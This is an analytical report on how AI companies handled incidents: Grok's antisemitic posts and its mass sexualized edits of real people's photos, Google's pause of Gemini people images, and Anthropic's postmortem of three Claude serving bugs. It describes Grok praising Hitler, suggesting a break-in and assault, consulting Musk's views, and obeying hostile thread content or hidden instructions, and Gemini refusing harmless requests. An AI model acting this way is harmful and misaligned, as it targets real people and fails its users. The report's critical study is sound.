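On July 8, Grok posted that people with surnames like "Steinberg" kept turning up in "extreme leftist activism." When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the supposed problem, it named Hitler. It also gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's house and sexually assaulting him. Maginative (2025) reports that Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission over insults to its politicians, and that Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after the chatbot insulted President Erdogan.

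That afternoon, Grok began answering only with images and then stopped answering, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The Grok account announced that xAI was removing "inappropriate" posts and had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok could post it. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reported the statement less than three hours after the shutdown.

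On July 9, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. That night, he and his staff spent an hour presenting a new model, Grok 4, without mentioning the previous day's posts, as Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) noted.

Deleting the posts was right, because they were still spreading hatred and threatening a real person. But the deletion also removed evidence that outsiders needed to check xAI's explanation. The company could have hidden the posts from the public and given researchers an archive of them and the messages Grok was answering.

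### How old instructions could produce the posts

On July 12, xAI (2025) apologized for Grok's "horrific behavior" and traced it to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot," meaning software that prepares the model's input. The July 7 update had unexpectedly added "deprecated" instructions, which xAI no longer meant to use, and they stayed active for 16 hours.

Staff used ablation to trace the posts to three of these instructions. The first was to "tell it like it is" and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The second was to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in the reply. The third was to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

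For example, a user might post an insult about an ethnic group and tag Grok. The software would send the model the post along with the instructions, and the model could reply in the same spirit. Grok's reply is also a public post, so it becomes part of the thread the model receives when the next user tags Grok. Each hostile reply makes another one more likely. Bing Chat had a similar weakness, but its users had to create the hostile text themselves, whereas on X it could come from strangers.

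xAI's explanation is plausible and more precise than Microsoft's explanation of Bing's behavior. But the company did not publish how often Grok wrote hateful replies with and without each instruction, so readers could not check its conclusion that the three instructions were the main cause.

### What the published prompts show

The July 6 prompt instructed Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to "shy away" from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported these lines on the morning of July 8, more than seven hours before xAI disabled Grok. The programmer Wyatt Walls, quoted in *No Grok No*, noticed that the same revision had removed warnings about posts on X and web search results.

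xAI mentioned none of this in its July 12 statement. It blamed an old line about not fearing to offend the politically correct, but its current prompt had contained a milder line with much the same aim. TechYes reports that GitHub showed this newer line as removed on the evening of July 8, which suggests that xAI suspected it at first. Later tests may have cleared it. If so, xAI should have reported that result, because the line was the explanation most outsiders already had in mind.

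Willison reported in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that he had searched the history of Grok's published prompts for the old line and not found it. The line's absence doesn't show that xAI invented it, because the company started publishing prompts only in May and could have retired the line earlier but left it in the code. Other parts of the restored text match the prompt published in May, which also told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical" and should not blindly defer to "mainstream authority or media." The resemblance supports xAI's claim that an update brought back old instructions.

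The antisemitic replies of July 5 are harder to explain. A user asked Grok whether "a particular group" was behind subversive themes in Hollywood films, and Grok pointed to Jewish executives, according to Fast Company (2025). In June, Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic, eWeek reports. The software update of July 7 came too late to have caused the July 5 replies. The prompt change of July 6 also came too late, unless xAI started using the new prompt before publishing it, which is possible because staff published the prompts by hand. The other possibility is that the improvement Musk announced on July 4 had changed Grok in some way that xAI has not explained.

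### Posts that nobody provoked

Musk put much of the responsibility on users when he said Grok was too easy to manipulate. xAI similarly wrote that it had disabled Grok because of "increased abusive usage." Some users were trying to make Grok write outrageous things, and those who succeeded posted screenshots.

The historian Angus Johnston called xAI's explanations "easily falsified," according to TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Johnston pointed to one of the most widely shared examples, in which Grok introduced antisemitism into a thread where nobody had posted anything bigoted, and persisted when several users objected. Engadget also found that Grok had made Nazi references without prompting in some cases.

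Johnston's objection refutes Musk's version, at least for that thread, and is strong evidence against any account that relies only on Grok copying other people's hatred. But the instruction not to fear giving offense could affect a reply even in a polite thread. xAI's list of faulty lines therefore explains more than its summary, which stressed Grok's vulnerability to extremist posts.

Invisible instructions from users may also have prompted some apparently unprovoked replies. *No Grok No* points out that users can include such instructions in messages to Grok, so a screenshot doesn't always show everything the model received. This makes any single example uncertain, but it is a weak explanation for a pattern that many users saw on the same day. xAI, which had the full inputs, did not attribute the replies to hidden instructions.

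Grok made the surname remark after a user asked it to identify a person in a screenshot. The name "Cindy Steinberg" belonged to an apparent troll account that had posted about children's deaths in the Texas floods. xAI's explanation is incomplete because copying the thread's angry tone might make Grok's answer angry, but it doesn't explain why Grok directed the anger at Jews.

### Was the fault independent of the model?

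xAI insisted that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model." In August, its head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, repeated this in a letter to members of Congress, calling the posts "a bug, plain and simple." Lim wrote that the incident had involved no changes to the model's parameters, its training data or its fine-tuning.

The lawmakers had anticipated this defense. In a July letter quoted in Jewish Insider's *Lawmakers demand answers from Musk over antisemitic Grok AI screeds* (2025), they asked why a reasonable observer shouldn't conclude that Grok's posts reflected patterns "embedded in its training data and model weights."

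Some outsiders suspected that xAI had changed the model itself. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought the update was probably a "soft launch" of Grok 4, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. Walls suspected the same thing, partly because Grok had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, the journalist Max Read thought a poor prompt and new training data had probably both contributed.

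Lim's denial contradicts these theories, and the timing supports it. The worst posts came during the 16 hours when the old instructions were active. *No Grok No* also relays reports that the public Grok behaved this way while the private version seemed normal. If both used the same model, the difference must have come from their instructions or other inputs. But xAI did not say in its July 12 explanation which model was running on X, information that would have helped settle the question.

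xAI was probably right that it did not alter the model on July 7, but the model may still have contributed to the posts. The three instructions that xAI blamed do not mention Jews or Hitler, so the model must have drawn that material from its training or from posts on X. A differently trained chatbot might have been merely rude when given the same instructions.

xAI did not report comparing the old lines' effect on Grok with their effect on other models. For example, if adding the lines raised hateful replies from 1 to 500 per million on Grok but only from 1 to 2 on another model, tests on Grok alone would correctly identify the lines as the trigger but would not show that Grok was unusually sensitive to them.

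Musk also undercut the company's explanation on the day it appeared. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level." He expected the next foundation model to do better. Musk was describing a general difficulty in steering Grok between two extremes, one of which he called "mechahitler," rather than reporting on the July 7 update, but he plainly did not think the problem was independent of the model.

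### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

Users found another problem on July 10, the day after xAI launched Grok 4. When they asked for a one-word answer about which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it searched for Musk's views first. Read suggested that the model did this because it identified with Musk. Another possible explanation was that someone had told it to consult him, but nobody had found such an instruction.

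By July 15, xAI had changed Grok's prompt and published an explanation, quoted by Willison (2025). According to xAI, when asked "What do you think?", Grok generated reasoning that an AI has no opinions. Because its reasoning also identified xAI as its maker, it looked up what the company or Musk had written to match its answer to their views. xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok that its answers must come from "independent analysis," not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

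The company had also found that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, which it does not have, it searched the internet, found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its answer. Deleting the original posts could not prevent this, because other people's posts and news articles about them were still online. The new prompt told Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity and to avoid searching for them.

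xAI handled this problem better than the antisemitic posts. Within five days of the discovery, it described two specific faults, explained how each arose and published the new wording. It also admitted that it still needed to fix the model, which it had not done in its July 12 statement. The prompt change was a stopgap, and Grok's attachment to its owner did not disappear. In November 2025, users found that Grok was praising Musk excessively and ranking him as the world's top human.

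### Would the May promises have prevented July?

If xAI had kept its promises exactly, Grok would probably still have posted antisemitic replies on July 8, but for fewer hours.

Publishing the prompts helped outsiders notice the July 6 change within two days. But xAI had not published the old instructions, so outsiders could not learn of them this way. Willison recommended that xAI's GitHub repository update automatically whenever the company put a new prompt into use. Even with automatic updates, someone would have had to read the restored lines overnight and recognize the danger, although most of the lines look harmless.

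Publishing prompts also doesn't reveal any other methods xAI uses to influence Grok. The February line about Musk and Trump was gone by April, but Grok still avoided its earlier criticism of them, according to The Decoder. This suggested that xAI was using other methods. When someone asked for more openness about them, the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied, "Good point." The published prompts were also incomplete. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* later found that Grok's website was exposing instructions for several characters, including one designed to convince users of conspiracy theories.

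The promised review was too narrow because xAI had designed it to stop employees from editing the prompt without approval. In July, by the company's account, a change to other software unintentionally altered the instructions. A better safeguard would have compared the complete text reaching the model with an approved version and blocked any difference, whether unauthorized or accidental.

The monitoring team could have made the most difference. The update went live at about 11 PM, when a round-the-clock team should have been working, but xAI reported noticing the replies only in the morning. It then left Grok running until 3:13 PM, at least three hours later. Monitors could also have investigated the replies about Jewish executives, which TechCrunch had reported on July 6. xAI did not say in its July statement whether it had ever set up the team.

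xAI described extensive checks before any change to Grok on X, including simulated conversations with different kinds of users, but did not say whether the July 7 update had gone through them. Either the tests missed a serious fault or the update bypassed them, and these failures need different fixes. Another group of lawmakers asked about testing before release in Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). They also asked whether there had been warning signs, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), and the replies of July 5 were one.

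### Speed, candor and adequacy

xAI was fast. In May, the replies stopped within hours, although the company took until late the next day to acknowledge them. In July, it disabled Grok about 16 hours after the faulty update, acknowledged the posts that evening and explained them four days later. Measured from TechCrunch's report of July 6, the acknowledgment took two days, which is still quick. It could have been faster on July 8 itself, because switching off the replies did not require knowing the cause.

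xAI's candor was uneven. Its July statement included exact times and the full text of the restored instructions, a level of detail that OpenAI had not matched in its postmortem on GPT-4o. But by starting its chronology at 11 PM on July 7, xAI left out the most important warning and avoided discussing Musk's announcement, the July 6 prompt and its own choice to make Grok less politically correct. These omissions matter more than the missing name in May, because they made a problem that had been developing for days look like a 16-hour accident. The statement also never mentioned Hitler or Jews, only "extremist views," "hate speech" and "unsavory posts."

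The May fix was inadequate because xAI treated the incident as one employee's misconduct and left other ways for untested instructions to reach the public. The July fix was better because xAI deleted the old instructions, reran the threads that had gone wrong, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. Lim later told lawmakers that the company had also introduced new tests. Outsiders could not verify most of this work, and it did not prevent the misuse of Grok's image editing at the end of the year.

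xAI also did little for the people Grok had targeted. It apologized to everyone who had experienced the behavior, but its statement did not mention the man whose home Grok had suggested breaking into. A threat like that can outlast the post, since a stranger may have saved the instructions. xAI should have contacted him directly and offered to preserve the evidence in case he needed it for the police or a lawsuit.

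## xAI and Grok's sexualized images of real people, December 2025 to January 2026

In the last week of 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok replied publicly with edited pictures, mostly of women and sometimes of children. Estimates of how many sexualized images it had posted by January 8 range from 1.8 million to 3 million.

xAI and its sister company X Corp., which runs the social network, say they became aware of the problem on December 28. In July, xAI had switched off Grok's replies on the day its staff noticed the antisemitic posts. This time the companies took 11 days to block the requests, and all the images in those estimates date from that period.

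### What users could do with other people's photographs

Grok was available through its own app, a website, a chatbot built into X and the public @grok account. xAI enabled the public account to make images in March 2025 and to edit them about a month later, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). A user could reply to a stranger's photograph and describe a change in ordinary words, and Grok would return a picture of the same person in a swimsuit, transparent clothing or a sexualized pose. A new model in July 2025 made the faces more faithful to the original.

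Pictures made in the app or the built-in chatbot stayed private unless the user shared a link. Those from @grok were public by default and appeared in the same thread as the original photograph, where friends and colleagues of the person pictured might see them. Other users could also see from each one that the request worked and how to word it.

On December 23 and 24, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the site, including other people's. The button probably encouraged the trend, but it sent users to Grok's own website, and the commissioner found that the problem arose mainly through the @grok account. That account had been editing photographs for about eight months.

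Wired reported on January 7 that people were also using the private versions of Grok, its website and app, to make far more explicit material, some of which appeared to show minors.

### How many images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between December 29 and January 8. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualized, which implies about 3 million in total, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The New York Times (2026), which covered nine days and counted only images of women, estimated more conservatively that at least 41% of posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualized images.

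Neither total is a count of victims. Software can't detect from a picture whether the person in it consented, so the totals may include images that adults made from photographs of themselves. One person may also appear in many images.

CCDH's estimate that 23,000 images showed children is less certain than its overall figure. It is based on about 100 images, or one in 200 of the sample, so chance alone could put it off by about 20% in either direction. Judging age from a picture adds further error. AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, examined another 20,000 images, from December 25 to January 1, and judged that 2% showed people aged 18 or younger. Only 30 of its images, or 0.15%, showed "young or very young" women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. The two groups used different categories, but the comparison suggests that the true number of sexualized images of children could be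 well below 23,000, though still in the thousands.

### From the first reports to the restrictions

| Date | Event | Days since December 28 |
|---|---|---|
| December 28, 2025 | X and xAI begin to investigate | 0 |
| January 5, 2026 | Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacts X | 8 |
| January 8 | xAI limits @grok's images to paying subscribers and blocks requests to sexualize identifiable people | 11 |
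| January 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | 15 |
| January 14 | xAI extends the block to the chatbot inside X and to Grok's app and website | 17 |
| January 15 | Ofcom welcomes the new measures and continues its investigation | 18 |

These intervals start from the date the companies gave. But on May 6, 2025, the news site 404 Media published an article headlined "Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X." The companies took 236 days from that date to start investigating and 247 to introduce the first block. Under the consumer-product rule, a company that learned of a hazard on May 6 would have had until May 29 at the latest to report it, almost seven months before X added the button.

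On December 28, the @grok account posted an apology for a sexualized image of two young girls. The account replies to users automatically, so the apology doesn't show that anyone at xAI decided to apologize. Journalists who asked the company for comment received the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies." On January 2, Musk posted that he "couldn't stop laughing" at a Grok picture of a toaster in a bikini.

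By January 5, X had said that it removed illegal content, suspended accounts and worked with the police, and that anyone who prompted Grok to make such content "will suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content." Punishing those users was right, but X did not explain why Grok had carried out their requests.

Ofcom gave X until January 9 to explain how it was protecting British users, and X met the deadline, according to Ofcom (2026). The limit to paying subscribers began on January 8. Paying users are easier to identify and therefore to deter, but the limit did nothing for the people in the photographs, and Grok's refusals included a link for buying a subscription. The Verge reported on January 9 that free users could still edit pictures through the edit button and Grok's own app.

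Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia suspended access the next day. xAI extended its restrictions on January 14, and both countries restored access within weeks. The timing suggests that outside pressure sped up the second set of restrictions, though xAI may already have been working on them.

### Whether the restrictions worked

The first measures seem to have had a large effect. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from over half around the end of December to nearly 10% on January 13 and 14.

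CBS News reported on January 26 that Grok still let people digitally undress others without their consent. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok would still make sexualized images even when the user said the subject had not consented, but it doesn't date the tests. Reuters' finding is especially damaging because that statement should have triggered a refusal.

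In March, X told the Canadian commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but it did not make clear what number had been halved. Halving CCDH's average of roughly 270,000 sexualized images a day would leave about 135,000 a day, though the remainder could be far smaller if X started from a later and lower figure. xAI gave no figures for Grok's own app and website.

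International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation in June found Grok was still hosting explicit fakes of well-known women. Leaving old images online is a different failure from making new ones, but it also continues to harm the women depicted.

### A malfunction or a permitted feature?

Musk said on January 14 that Grok makes images only when users request them, that "adversarial hacking" could sometimes lead it to do something unexpected, and that xAI fixed such bugs at once. The companies similarly told Canada's commissioner that "adversarial users" had got around the safeguards with innocent-sounding words.

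Some users disguised their requests, but many others asked Grok plainly to show people in bikinis, which is not hacking. Reuters counted 102 such attempts in ten minutes on January 2. xAI took 11 days to introduce its first block.

Musk also wrote that he knew of "literally zero" images by Grok that showed naked minors. That may have been true, but most critics were also objecting to images of children in revealing clothing. The @grok account had apologized for one such image 17 days earlier.

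Whether Grok's behavior was anomalous depends on the image. xAI's rules for users prohibited sexualizing children and depicting real people "in a pornographic manner," so images of either kind went against the company's stated intentions. Pictures that put an adult stranger in a bikini are harder to classify. They are degrading without the person's consent, but many are not pornographic, and xAI had promoted a "spicy" mode for its image tool. When Grok made such pictures before January, it seems to have been doing roughly what the product allowed. The January restriction on editing real people into revealing clothing looks more like a new policy than a bug fix.

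Whether a product malfunctioned or worked as designed affects how much blame xAI deserves, and for what. When a model breaks its maker's rules despite reasonable safeguards, critics can fairly ask how well the company tested it and how quickly it reacted. But a company is responsible from the first day for a product that works as designed, and it can't claim to be surprised by the results. It can only argue that the benefits justify the risk, and almost none of the many good uses of an image editor require undressing strangers in photos.

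X and xAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. The Office answered that the companies had built, released and hosted the tool as a business, and were accountable for it. Jasmine Samra, a lawyer at the firm Gowling WLG, reads the decision as a warning that AI companies may have to answer for foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The regulator has the better argument, because the company can be guilty even when the user is too, and misuse was easy to foresee after May 2025.

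### What the companies had assessed beforehand

xAI had in fact foreseen part of the problem. Its privacy assessment of Grok, a document that is meant to identify risks to people's personal information, noted that someone could use the system to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Besides its general safeguards, xAI relied on limiting how many requests people could make without logging in. That limit was of little use against abuse through @grok, because anyone who tags the account is already logged in to X.

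The assessment rated the occasional generation of sexualized deepfakes as a "low" risk and did not cover the possibility that large numbers of users might make them at once. The central mistake was that xAI did not assess the @grok account separately, reasoning that it was only "an alternative means of access" to existing services. The same edit does far more damage in a public thread than in a private chat, even if the software processes the photograph the same way.

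X had assessed the image model that Grok adopted in December 2024 but did not update the assessment for that model's July 2025 replacement until March 2026. In the update, X claimed that the December 2025 incident "evidences the effectiveness of this incident response protocol," but the commissioner disagreed.

The EU's Digital Services Act also required X to assess the risks of its service. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, none of X's three annual reports under the act mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item."

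Vergnolle also cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. In May 2025, after the "white genocide" posts, xAI had promised to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours a week, so the safety team could not have done this alone, though the monitors may have belonged to another team.

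### The regulators

Canada's privacy commissioner was the quickest to reach a conclusion. On June 11, 2026, the office found that both companies had broken federal privacy law by using people's personal information to create sexualized deepfakes without valid consent, and it called their response "insufficient and untimely." The companies disagreed with the findings and refused to suspend the image tool pending proof that their safeguards worked, but agreed to annual independent audits and regular monitoring. The commissioner considered the case unresolved because the companies had described more safeguards without showing that they were effective. In a news release, the office called for privacy laws with financial penalties and the power to issue orders.

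Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Nine months after opening its case, it had made no finding. In February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Britain's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, provides search or produces pornographic material, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Ofcom could therefore pursue X over the public images, but not xAI, which developed Grok.

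Ofcom then planned to audit X and Grok in February and March, using its own test accounts. On October 14, it narrowed the investigation to focus on illegal content and set aside the duties that specifically protect children from harmful content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that some unverified accounts could see pornography on X, but X had corrected this fault, which was not directly related to the Grok reports.

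The EU opened its investigation on January 26. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), one question is whether X sent regulators a risk assessment of Grok's functions before adding them to the site. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* explains that X may have broken Article 42 of the act if it did not, and that failing to assess or reduce the risks would breach Articles 34 and 35. On December 3, more than ten months later, Vergnolle described the case as still pending. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect that week, and Vergnolle questioned whether Europe needed new rules more than enforcement of its existing ones.

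In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation on January 14, and nine days later 35 state attorneys general called on xAI to stop Grok from producing sexual deepfakes. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued the company in March over abusive images that a Grok user had made from pictures of them. The city of Baltimore sued the same month under consumer protection law. Plaintiffs have also alleged that xAI left out "industry-standard guardrails" and that it trained its model on child sexual abuse material.

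### Speed, candor and adequacy

xAI was slow. It took 11 days to introduce a partial block after the date on which it admits it knew, and about eight months after the first press report. The harm was serious and visible to anyone who opened the site. The company could have switched off the editing of photographs of people within hours and restored it later, much as Google had paused Gemini's pictures of people in February 2024.

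xAI was less candid than in July, when it at least published a timeline and the faulty instructions. This time, a Canadian regulator gave the most detailed public account of what the companies knew and assessed. Musk's talk of hacking obscured how easily users had obtained the images, and X's claim that the episode proved its protocol effective is hard to take seriously.

The remedy was inadequate, although the January blocks clearly reduced the number of new images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on January 15, and that an image could remain available at its direct address even after X removed the post. X told the Canadian commissioner that it had searched for abusive posts, suspended repeat offenders and reported some to the police. It did not list contacting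 the people depicted, which would have been easy in many cases because Grok had posted the image in reply to the person's own post.

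## Google's pause of Gemini's pictures of people and Anthropic's report on three bugs

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people two days after complaints about them spread. It left the feature off for six months and explained only part of the fault. In August 2025, customers began to complain that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, was giving worse answers. Anthropic was slow to find the bugs responsible and took about a month to repair most of them. It then explained them well, in a report with more technical detail than OpenAI's postmortem on GPT-4o.

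### Gemini's false historical pictures

Google added an image generator to the Gemini app in early February 2024. By February 20, users were posting its mistakes on X. PCMag's *Google Pauses Gemini's Image Generation of People to Fix Historical Inaccuracies* (2024) describes screenshots in which Gemini showed an 1820s German couple as a Native American man and an Indian woman, and put Asian and Indigenous soldiers in the 1929 German military. Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024) reports that Gemini sometimes declined to depict white people.

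| Date in 2024 | Event | Days since February 20 |
|---|---|---|
| February 20 | Complaints spread on X | 0 |
| February 21 | Jack Krawczyk, who leads the product, acknowledges the inaccuracies | 1 |
| February 22 | Google pauses all pictures of people | 2 |
| February 23 | Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explains the fault | 3 |
| February 26 | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, expects the function back within weeks | 6 |
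| February 27 | Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, writes to staff | 7 |
| August 28 | Google announces the return of pictures of people | 190 |

Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave two causes of the errors. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players may not want them all to look alike. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range." Over time, the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests as if they were sensitive.

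Raghavan did not describe how the tuning worked. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* reports that Gemini rewrote users' requests to make the pictures more diverse. If a user typed "German soldiers, 1929," for example, the software might add "of various ethnicities," and the image model would follow the longer request.

Google rewrote requests because image models learn from pictures that overrepresent some groups, so a plain request for a chief executive may produce only white men. Deleting the added words would have brought that bias back, so the software had to recognize when a request already implied who should appear, as one for a medieval king of England does and one for a person walking a dog does not. Even a request for a medieval court can be ambiguous, because some users may want to reimagine it with a different cast. Dave Willner, formerly head of trust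 and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem could be solved with a lot of work, but that Google's staff probably had too little time and support to do it properly.

This fault was much easier to foresee than Bing Chat's hostility in long conversations, because a tester could have found it by asking for pictures of a few historical figures. In early March, Google's cofounder Sergey Brin conceded that the failure was "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*).

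Raghavan's post did not explain why testing had missed the fault, and AP fairly called it a "partial explanation." The post was also vague about when the model had become too cautious. Testers should have noticed the change before the launch if it happened during development, and the company should have caught it through monitoring if it happened in the three weeks after the launch.

The post also covered only pictures, although users had found strange written answers too, including one that equated Elon Musk's influence on society with Hitler's. Pichai's memo covered both, and in it he called the biased responses "completely unacceptable." He promised better launch procedures and more testing, but he wrote the memo for staff, and the public read it because Semafor obtained it.

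Brin was more open about the written answers, saying that Google did not know why its model "leans left in many cases." He also said that Gemini should by then be "at least 80% better" on the test cases Google had covered. Outsiders could not check that figure without the test cases, and they could not generate pictures of people during the pause.

### A pause of weeks that lasted six months

On February 22, Google promised to release an improved version "soon" (Fortune, 2024). Raghavan was more careful the next day. He gave no date and said Google would improve the function significantly and test it extensively before turning it back on. On February 26, Hassabis gave a timeframe. Bloomberg's *DeepMind Chief Says Google's Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon* (2024) reported it as the "next couple of weeks," while Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks*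 (2024) quoted his looser full remark, "next couple of weeks, few weeks."

Google announced on August 28 that Gemini would resume generating pictures of people, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). That was 188 days after the pause began and 26 weeks after Hassabis's forecast. CBS News' *Google relaunches Gemini AI tool that lets users create images of people* reports that early access was limited to paying subscribers and, at first, to English. Google still did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any depictions of minors.

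Hassabis's forecast was badly wrong, but Google did better to miss his date and keep to Raghavan's condition than to bring back a function that still didn't work. Google must have been under considerable pressure to restore it early, since it was racing its competitors and the episode had set off a $90 billion selloff in the shares of its parent company, Alphabet.

Google did not explain the delay when it brought back pictures of people. Its August announcement, *New in Gemini*, mentioned neither the pause nor the historical errors. It listed better evaluations, testers' attempts to provoke bad output, and clear product principles, much as Pichai's memo had, but gave no results. Because the pictures returned with a new image model, Imagen 3, readers could not tell whether the old model had been hard to fix or Google had decided to wait for its successor.

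Google did very well on speed and on stopping the harm. It acknowledged the problem within a day of the February 20 complaints and acted without waiting for a diagnosis. Because the pause covered every picture of a person, it blocked many harmless ones, but users could not get around it by rewording a request. Google was moderately candid. Its first explanation was quick and plausible, but the company never added the dated account of testing and approval that a postmortem would include.

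### Three bugs in Claude

Anthropic's problem in 2025 was harder for users to recognize than Gemini's false pictures of German soldiers, because Claude can give a mediocre answer even when nothing is broken. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the decline in the quality of Claude's answers to three bugs in the systems that run it. The bugs overlapped in late August.

| Bug | What went wrong | Models affected | Dates in 2025 |
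|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long ones | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4, with the last repairs by September 18 |
| Corrupted output | Servers favored words and characters that did not belong | Opus 4 and 4.1 | August 25 to 28 |
| | | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 |
| Word selection | Software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | Haiku 3.5 | Late August to September 4 |
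| | | Probably some of Opus 3 | Late August to September 12 |
| | | Probably some of Sonnet 4 | Late August to early September |

Starting on August 5, the routing bug sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing to handle a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic among servers, and the share of misrouted requests rose. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

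About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Even a low error rate can affect many people if they use a product often. If 0.8% of sessions started on the wrong server, someone who started 45 sessions would have about a 30% chance of encountering the bug. If 16% did, the chance would be about the same after two sessions.

Anthropic did not explain why those servers gave worse answers to ordinary requests. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a Hacker News discussion named after the report, one reader guessed that a method for saving memory in long conversations might worsen answers in short ones. In *Anthropic full postmortem*, Kellogg (2025) presumed that the servers ran a differently trained version of the model.

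The corrupted output came from a configuration error on servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for AI. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The word-selection bug affected a later step. For each position in an answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible token. Software then discards the unlikely tokens and picks at random among the rest, favoring the more probable ones. Suppose that, in a sentence about France's capital, the model gives "Paris" 90%, "located" 6% and "Lyon" 4%. If the software mistakenly drops "Paris," it will pick "located" 60% of the time and "Lyon" 40%, making the answer wrong even though the model's probabilities were correct.

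To save time, the TPU servers used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. A hidden bug in the compiler, the program that turns code into chip instructions, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. Engineers had seen one symptom in December 2024, when the most likely token occasionally disappeared, and had added a workaround.

Engineers later found the apparent cause. Some steps in the calculation used 16-bit numbers, while others used more precise 32-bit numbers. The 16-bit format Anthropic used can't distinguish 0.4010 from 0.4005, so two steps could rank different tokens as most probable. In late August 2025, engineers corrected this mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the compiler bug. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

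### Why tests and complaints did not reveal the bugs

Anthropic's tests were not sensitive enough. Suppose Claude normally answers 70% of a 1,000-question test correctly, and a misrouted request is 10 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the expected score falls by 0.08 points. Chance alone typically moves a score on such a test by about 1.4 points. Even if 16% of requests were misrouted, the expected score would fall by only 1.6 points.

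Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it may pass a coding test that checks only whether the finished program works, even though a customer watching the work would see the error. Anthropic had not been running its quality tests continuously on the systems that served customers, which made a routing fault especially easy to miss.

Users noticed the decline, but some reported foreign characters and others poor reasoning, and the bugs affected different models at different rates. On Google's cloud service, under 0.0004% of requests to Claude were misrouted, while on Amazon's service the share peaked at 0.18%. The routing was "sticky," meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. One customer could therefore get bad answers repeatedly while a colleague with similar requests noticed nothing.

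The word-selection bug was even more erratic. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug behaved differently when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic's privacy controls made complaints even harder to reproduce.

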